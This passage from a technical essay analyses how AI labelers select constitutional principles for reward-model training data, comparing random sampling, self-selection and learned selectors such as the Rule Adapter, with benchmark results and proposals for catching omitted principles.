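But random sampling misses a relevant principle equally often in all kinds of cases, so every principle influences some of the labels. Take 1,000 comparisons in which one answer is more candid and the two are otherwise equal. Suppose the candor principle is drawn in about 188 of them and decides the label each time. If the other 812 labels are coin flips, about 594 of the 1,000 labels favor the candid answer, and a reward model trained on them will learn to score candid answers higher. A labeler that never names candor in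 these cases produces about 500 labels each way, and collecting more labels from it doesn't help.

This argument depends on the other labels being close to coin flips. If the labeler generally prefers the less candid answer, those other labels can outweigh the 188 good ones. The candid answer gets a majority only if the labeler picks it more than 38% of the time when the candor principle is absent. Kyrychenko and colleagues' test of mismatched principles shows that labels made under an irrelevant principle can be far from random. On the hard pairs in RubricBench, judges without criteria were right between 39% and 57% of the time, so some of them would barely exceed 38%.

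Random sampling also applies narrow principles mostly to cases where they are irrelevant. Suppose a principle about medical advice matters in 1,000 of 100,000 cases. If three of 16 principles are drawn at random for each case, the medical principle will be used in about 188 of those cases and about 18,600 others, so 99% of the labels it could influence have nothing to do with medicine. A developer can reduce this problem by letting the labeler answer "irrelevant" and discarding those labels, but that again relies on the labeler to judge relevance.

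### When to use which

Apparently no experiment has compared all three methods using the same labeler and constitution, so choosing between them requires inference. Random sampling makes most sense for a list of broad, overlapping principles, such as the one in Constitutional AI, where nearly any draw gives the labeler a usable question. It also makes sense if the labeler judges relevance so poorly in some kinds of cases that it omits the right principle more than four times in five. With a long list of narrow principles and a capable labeler, self-selection should do much better on average. A separate selector is worth building if it can learn from information the labeler lacks, such as people's judgments about which principles matter.

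Bell and colleagues offer some indirect evidence about random draws. They trained one copy of the small open model Olmo-3-7B with Reflect-Reasoning, which works from the whole list of principles, and another with Constitutional AI's random draws. They then gave both copies principles that Reflect-Reasoning had not used in training. Claude Opus 4.8 compared their answers and preferred the Reflect-Reasoning model's 77% of the time on general principles, 72% in medicine and 59% in finance.

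This result favors reading the whole list, but it doesn't isolate the effect of choosing principles, because the Reflect-Reasoning model also revises its answer before replying and its training prepared it for unfamiliar principles. Constitutional AI, by contrast, trains a model to follow one fixed set.

### The Rule Adapter

The most direct comparison comes from *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models*, which introduced a separate selector called the Rule Adapter. The researchers had GPT-4 write 400 safety rules, then removed overlapping ones until 100 remained. Some are about particular harms, such as promoting hacking, and others are as general as "best builds trust".

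To find out which rules matter for a pair of answers, they had Llama3-70B judge whether each answer followed each rule. A rule's score ψ is the probability of "yes" minus the probability of "no", so it lies between −1 and 1. They then chose the five rules with the highest values of:

|ψᵢ(answer A) − ψᵢ(answer B)| + γ × similarity(prompt, rule i)

The first term is the difference between the answers' scores. The second measures how close in meaning the rule is to the prompt, and γ, which the researchers set to 2, controls how much that closeness counts. SALMON also used the largest difference, but it let a single principle decide and had no term for relevance.

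Scoring two answers on 100 rules takes 200 judgments per pair. The researchers did this for 63,000 pairs, then trained a small model, the Rule Adapter (based on Llama-3.2-3B), to predict the five chosen rules directly. For a new pair, the Rule Adapter selects five rules, Llama3-70B scores both answers on them, and the answer with the higher average is labeled as preferred. The researchers used 1,000 such labels to train a reward model, RAMO.

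The paper's examples show that the relevance term is too weak. In one, a user asks for trending pet topics for a short video, and the five selected rules include one about "privacy-preserving practices". The animal welfare rule, the most relevant in the pool, was not selected because both answers satisfied it. Relevance added 0.52 to its total and 0.22 to that of the least relevant rule, so relevance can separate two rules in this pool by at most 0.30, which is less than the privacy rule's lead of 0.49 on the first term.

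In another example, a user asks the model to talk like Chandler, the sarcastic character from *Friends*. The two answers differ in politeness, and the five rules are mostly about being polite and not judgmental. The nicer, less sarcastic answer therefore wins, even though the user asked for an impression.

### What the theorem assumes

The researchers also prove a theorem in support of choosing the largest differences. Let H be the truth about which answer is better, +1 for A and −1 for B, and let Tᵢ be the vote of rule i. The mutual information between the votes and H measures how much the votes reduce uncertainty about H. According to the theorem, the rules with the largest differences maximize it. The proof models each vote like this, where dᵢ is the difference ψᵢ(A) − ψᵢ(B):

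P(Tᵢ = +1 when H = +1) = σ(dᵢ)

P(Tᵢ = +1 when H = −1) = σ(−dᵢ)

If dᵢ is 2, the rule favors the truly better answer 88% of the time. The model thus assumes that rules are more reliable when they separate the answers more, which is most of what the theorem would need to prove. In the earlier example about the date of a treaty, the creativity rule separated the answers most but favored the wrong one.

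The equations also give an odd result when the rule favors B. If dᵢ is −2, they imply that the rule is wrong 88% of the time. Mutual information is the same as when dᵢ is 2, since a vote that is reliably wrong is as informative as one that is reliably right. But the labeling step uses every score as it is, without reversing the ones that are reliably wrong.

The proof also assumes that the rules' votes are independent once H is known, and it adds up the information from each. Adding is a mistake, because three rules with a difference of 2 would supply 0.47 bits each, or 1.42 in total, when the answer to an A-or-B question contains only 1 bit. The conclusion still holds, because under these assumptions replacing a less reliable vote with a more reliable one never makes the result worse. But independence is doubtful in practice. For a prompt about social media advice for armed forces, three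 of the five selected rules were about privacy, so their votes were more like one vote counted three times.

### Did it beat random rules?

The researchers trained the same starting model on labels made in different ways, then tested each version on the 740 safety questions in RewardBench, a set of answer pairs for testing reward models.

| Source of the labels | Safety score |
|---|---|
| Rule Adapter picks five rules | 95.1% |
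| All 100 rules | 93.9% |
| GPT-4 picks the better answer, no rules | 93.4% |
| Five random rules for each pair | 93.3% |
| Five random rules, the same for every pair | 92.9% |
| GPT-4 picks five rules | 92.8% |
| Starting model, no new labels | 92.7% |

The rules that GPT-4 picked did no better than random ones. They scored half a point lower, but that is only about four questions, too few to show that they did worse. This isn't quite self-selection, since GPT-4 seems to have chosen the rules for Llama3-70B to apply. GPT-4 is also far behind current labelers. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a model's choice must beat chance, at least when the pool contains many broad rules.

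The Rule Adapter beats random rules by about 13 questions because it leads to more refusals. RAMO scored 91.2% on questions that a model should not answer, compared with 79.9% with random rules. On safe questions that sound alarming, it scored 93.2%, compared with 95.4% with random rules.

Even that lead is probably overstated, because the researchers tuned the method on the same benchmark they tested it on. In their tuning runs, five rules scored 94.9%, while every other number they tried, from one to 100, scored between 93.6% and 94.2%. If five were really the best number, three or ten would probably do nearly as well, so the higher score at five may be partly chance.

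The Rule Adapter is also less independent of the labeler than it looks, because it learned which rules matter from Llama3-70B's scores. If Llama3-70B fails to detect that one answer is more candid than the other, it will give them nearly equal scores on candor, and the Rule Adapter will learn to skip candor in such cases.

A newer selector, described in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026), uses a similar idea with better statistics. A criterion that nearly every answer passes does little to identify the best answer, just as an easy exam question does little to identify the best student. The selector estimates how informative each criterion is for the current answers, has a judge check the most informative one, updates its estimates and repeats. A model trained this way with half the criteria scored within 0.1 points of one trained the usual way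 with all of them. When both methods used all the criteria, the new one scored 1.7 points higher, so halving the number may have removed most of the gain.

This kind of selector could be dangerous for safety principles. In its formula, a criterion that 99% of answers pass is only about a ninth as informative as an equally sharp one that half of them pass. The selector might therefore almost never check a principle against helping with violence, even though the rare failure is the one that matters. The method also assumes that all the criteria measure one underlying quality, which doesn't hold for a constitution whose principles can conflict.

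### Borrowing criteria from similar cases

A selector can learn from people instead. *RubricRAG* does this for judges that write their own rubrics. It finds the past prompts most similar to the new one, then adds the rubrics people wrote for them to the model's instructions as examples. For health questions, the researchers gave Qwen3-14B 20 examples with rubrics written by physicians.

They measured how closely rankings based on the model's rubric scores matched rankings based on the physicians' rubric scores, where 1 is a perfect match.

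| Examples in the prompt | Reasoning before writing | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | 0.43 |
| Random prompts | Yes | 0.47 |
| Similar prompts | Yes | 0.50 |
| Similar prompts | No | 0.55 |

Retrieving similar cases helped, but random examples from the same collection gave a slightly larger improvement over having none. Turning off the model's reasoning gave the largest improvement. Much of the examples' benefit probably comes from showing the model what a physician's rubric looks like.

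With retrieval, the share of physicians' criteria with no adequate match in the model's rubric also fell, from 56% to 41% by a fairly loose measure of similarity. But the share of criteria pairs that overlapped rose from 13% to 17%. In one case, a woman is in labor at a rural health post with no surgical unit. The new rubric rewards telling her to arrange a transfer and separately penalizes failing to tell her, so the same point counts twice. It still leaves out some of the physicians' most practical criteria, such as raising the hips if the umbilical cord slips out first.

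A developer could apply the same method to a constitution by having people mark the relevant principles in a few hundred cases, then showing the labeler the marked cases most similar to the one it is labeling. This would help least with unusual cases, which have no similar marked cases.

### Learning what separates two answers

The criteria in *Support Vector Rubrics*, which worked nearly as well as human ones on RubricBench, come from a different kind of request to a model. The usual request is to describe a good answer, which produces criteria such as clarity that both answers may satisfy. Sun and colleagues instead show a model two answers, one of which people preferred, and ask what tells them apart. They collect the results in a bank of about 1,000 criteria. A small network then weights the criteria for each prompt, looking only at the words in the prompt, and the comparison uses the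 top six:

F = Σ αᵢ(x) wᵢ zᵢ

Here αᵢ(x) is the weight of criterion i for prompt x, wᵢ is its weight across all prompts, and zᵢ is the judge's verdict on that criterion, positive if it favors answer A. Answer A wins if F is positive.

Training runs for three rounds. After each of the first two, the researchers find the pairs that the judge gets wrong or only barely right using the current criteria. They have a model write a plausible but worse answer for each pair, then ask for new criteria that would catch the difference. Unlike repeated sampling, this method looks for missing criteria in the cases where the judge is failing.

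The choice of criteria explains only part of GPT-OSS-120B's 82.8% accuracy on RubricBench. When the researchers kept the same six criteria for each prompt but counted them equally, accuracy fell to 64.3%, only about five points above what the judge achieved with criteria it wrote itself. Going back to the usual request for a description of a good answer lowered accuracy by 9.3 points. So the method's success depends heavily on knowing how much each criterion should count, which a plain constitution doesn't specify.

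The bank also works with other judges. Across five models it averaged 80.6%, compared with 57.3% for criteria the judges wrote themselves. On three ordinary reward-model benchmarks, however, it gave GPT-OSS-120B almost no advantage over using no criteria. It also lowered safety accuracy from 91.4% to 82.8% on RewardBench and from 83.3% to 72.4% on RewardBench 2. A selector that uses only the words in a prompt may miss a harmful request phrased in innocent language, and the general preference data behind the bank may contain few such requests.

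The most encouraging result is that the judge mostly failed on different pairs with the learned criteria than with the human criteria. It got 197 of 1,147 pairs wrong with the learned criteria and 194 with the human criteria. Only 42 pairs were wrong in both cases, compared with about 33 expected if the failures were independent. Two language models doing the same task, by contrast, make heavily correlated errors. This suggests that a second source of criteria may protect against omissions better than a second model, though developers would still need a way to choose between the sources when they disagree.

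### Stored instructions with conditions

A skill is a stored file of instructions that a model can load for a particular kind of task. A skill for judging can contain instructions on when a principle applies as well as what it requires. *Beyond Rubrics* (Yue, Wu and colleagues, 2026) builds one skill for each domain, such as factual questions or safety. A strong model studies 100 cases with known answers and the judge's attempts at them. It then writes several procedures for judging, keeps the ones that score best on those cases, and adds principles for specific conditions. The judge receives the finished skill with every case in that domain, so it doesn't have to write or retrieve anything.

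The table shows accuracy on RewardBench 2.

| Judge | No criteria | Its own rubric | Stored skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 57.0% | 50.6% | 70.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 68.3% | 68.7% | 86.8% |

On the safety questions, DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 68.0% with no criteria, 60.9% with its own rubrics and 96.4% with the skill. DeepSeek-V4-Flash also sorted a sample of the failures Qwen3-8B made when using rubrics it wrote itself, and classed 34% as missing criteria, a problem a standing instruction avoids because the model doesn't have to write it.

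Some of the gain must come from learning the benchmark's conventions, because the 100 cases came from the same benchmark as the test. The researchers also told the system which domain each case belonged to. This matters because a skill from the wrong domain can do serious harm. One learned from questions about staying on topic lowered accuracy on factual questions by 21 points. A single skill built for a mixture of domains helped stronger judges but not Qwen3-4B or Qwen3-8B. A constitution covers many domains, so a developer using skills would need either a strong labeler or an earlier step that judges which domain's skill is relevant to each case.

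*Skill-RM* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) leaves more of the selection to the judge. Its bank contains rubrics, checklists and programs for checking answers, each with a statement of when it applies. The judge, Qwen3.5-27B, follows a written procedure to identify which items a case needs, and opens only those. Its accuracy averaged 86.2% on three benchmarks, compared with 83.9% with no bank and 81.0% with the bank's full contents in the prompt.

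This is the best evidence that self-selection can work when each item comes with its own conditions. It also shows that giving a labeler everything isn't a safe way to avoid omissions. But the procedure also makes the judge gather evidence for each criterion before it decides, so better selection may not fully explain the result. Chen and colleagues don't report how often the judge failed to open something it needed.

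### Designing for fewer omissions

A developer who keeps self-selection can still change how the labeler does it. The simplest change is to ask for a yes or no on every principle instead of a free list. If a labeler leaves candor off a free list, nobody can tell whether it considered candor and rejected it or never thought of it. A "no" is at least a judgment that someone can check. It also comes with a probability, which lets the developer decide how cautious to be. If omitting a relevant principle does c times as much harm as including an irrelevant one, the labeler should include every principle whose probability p of being relevant satisfies:

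p > 1 / (1 + c)

With c at 5, it should include anything above 17%. This assumes the probabilities are reasonably accurate, which the developer would have to test.

The labeler should decide whether a principle applies before it says which answer the principle favors. In the Rule Adapter work, Llama3-70B's yes and no probabilities fluctuated when a rule was off-topic, such as an animal-protection rule applied to a question about cybercrime. Adding "irrelevant" as a third choice made the scores more stable.

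Writers of a constitution can also state in each principle when it applies, as in the improved principles from Clifford and colleagues. This gives the labeler something specific to check for in the request. But the condition only helps if the labeler considers the principle, so it works best when the labeler must also mark every principle as applying or not.

Some principles, such as candor and the avoidance of serious harm, are too important to leave to selection. A developer could apply these to every case and let the labeler choose the rest. *Task-Adaptive Rubrics for GUI Reward Modeling* (2026) uses a similar method to judge agents that operate a computer through its screen. The method retrieves a fixed rubric for the category of task, then adds criteria for the particular case. The fixed part should stay short, given Chen and colleagues' results when they included everything.

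Using a selector from another model family is easy to try but may not help much, since models from different companies often make the same mistakes. The selector would probably help more if it had also learned from people's judgments about which principles apply.

Finally, a developer can test the principles that the labeler leaves out. If the labeler names three of 16, the developer can add one of the other 13 at random and run the comparison again. A wrongly omitted principle, such as candor, would then be added in about 77 of every 1,000 similar cases. That is too few to change what a reward model learns, but if adding candor reverses most of those 77 verdicts, the developer has found that the labeler omits candor in cases where it matters.

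This check won't catch a labeler that ignores candor even when shown the principle, so people should also review some of the principles it omits. If they check one omitted principle from each of 300 random cases and find none relevant, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all omitted principles are relevant. But with 13 omitted per case, up to 13% of cases could still be missing a relevant principle. To get that figure below 1%, they would have to check all 13 principles in each of the 300 cases, which takes 3,900 judgments.
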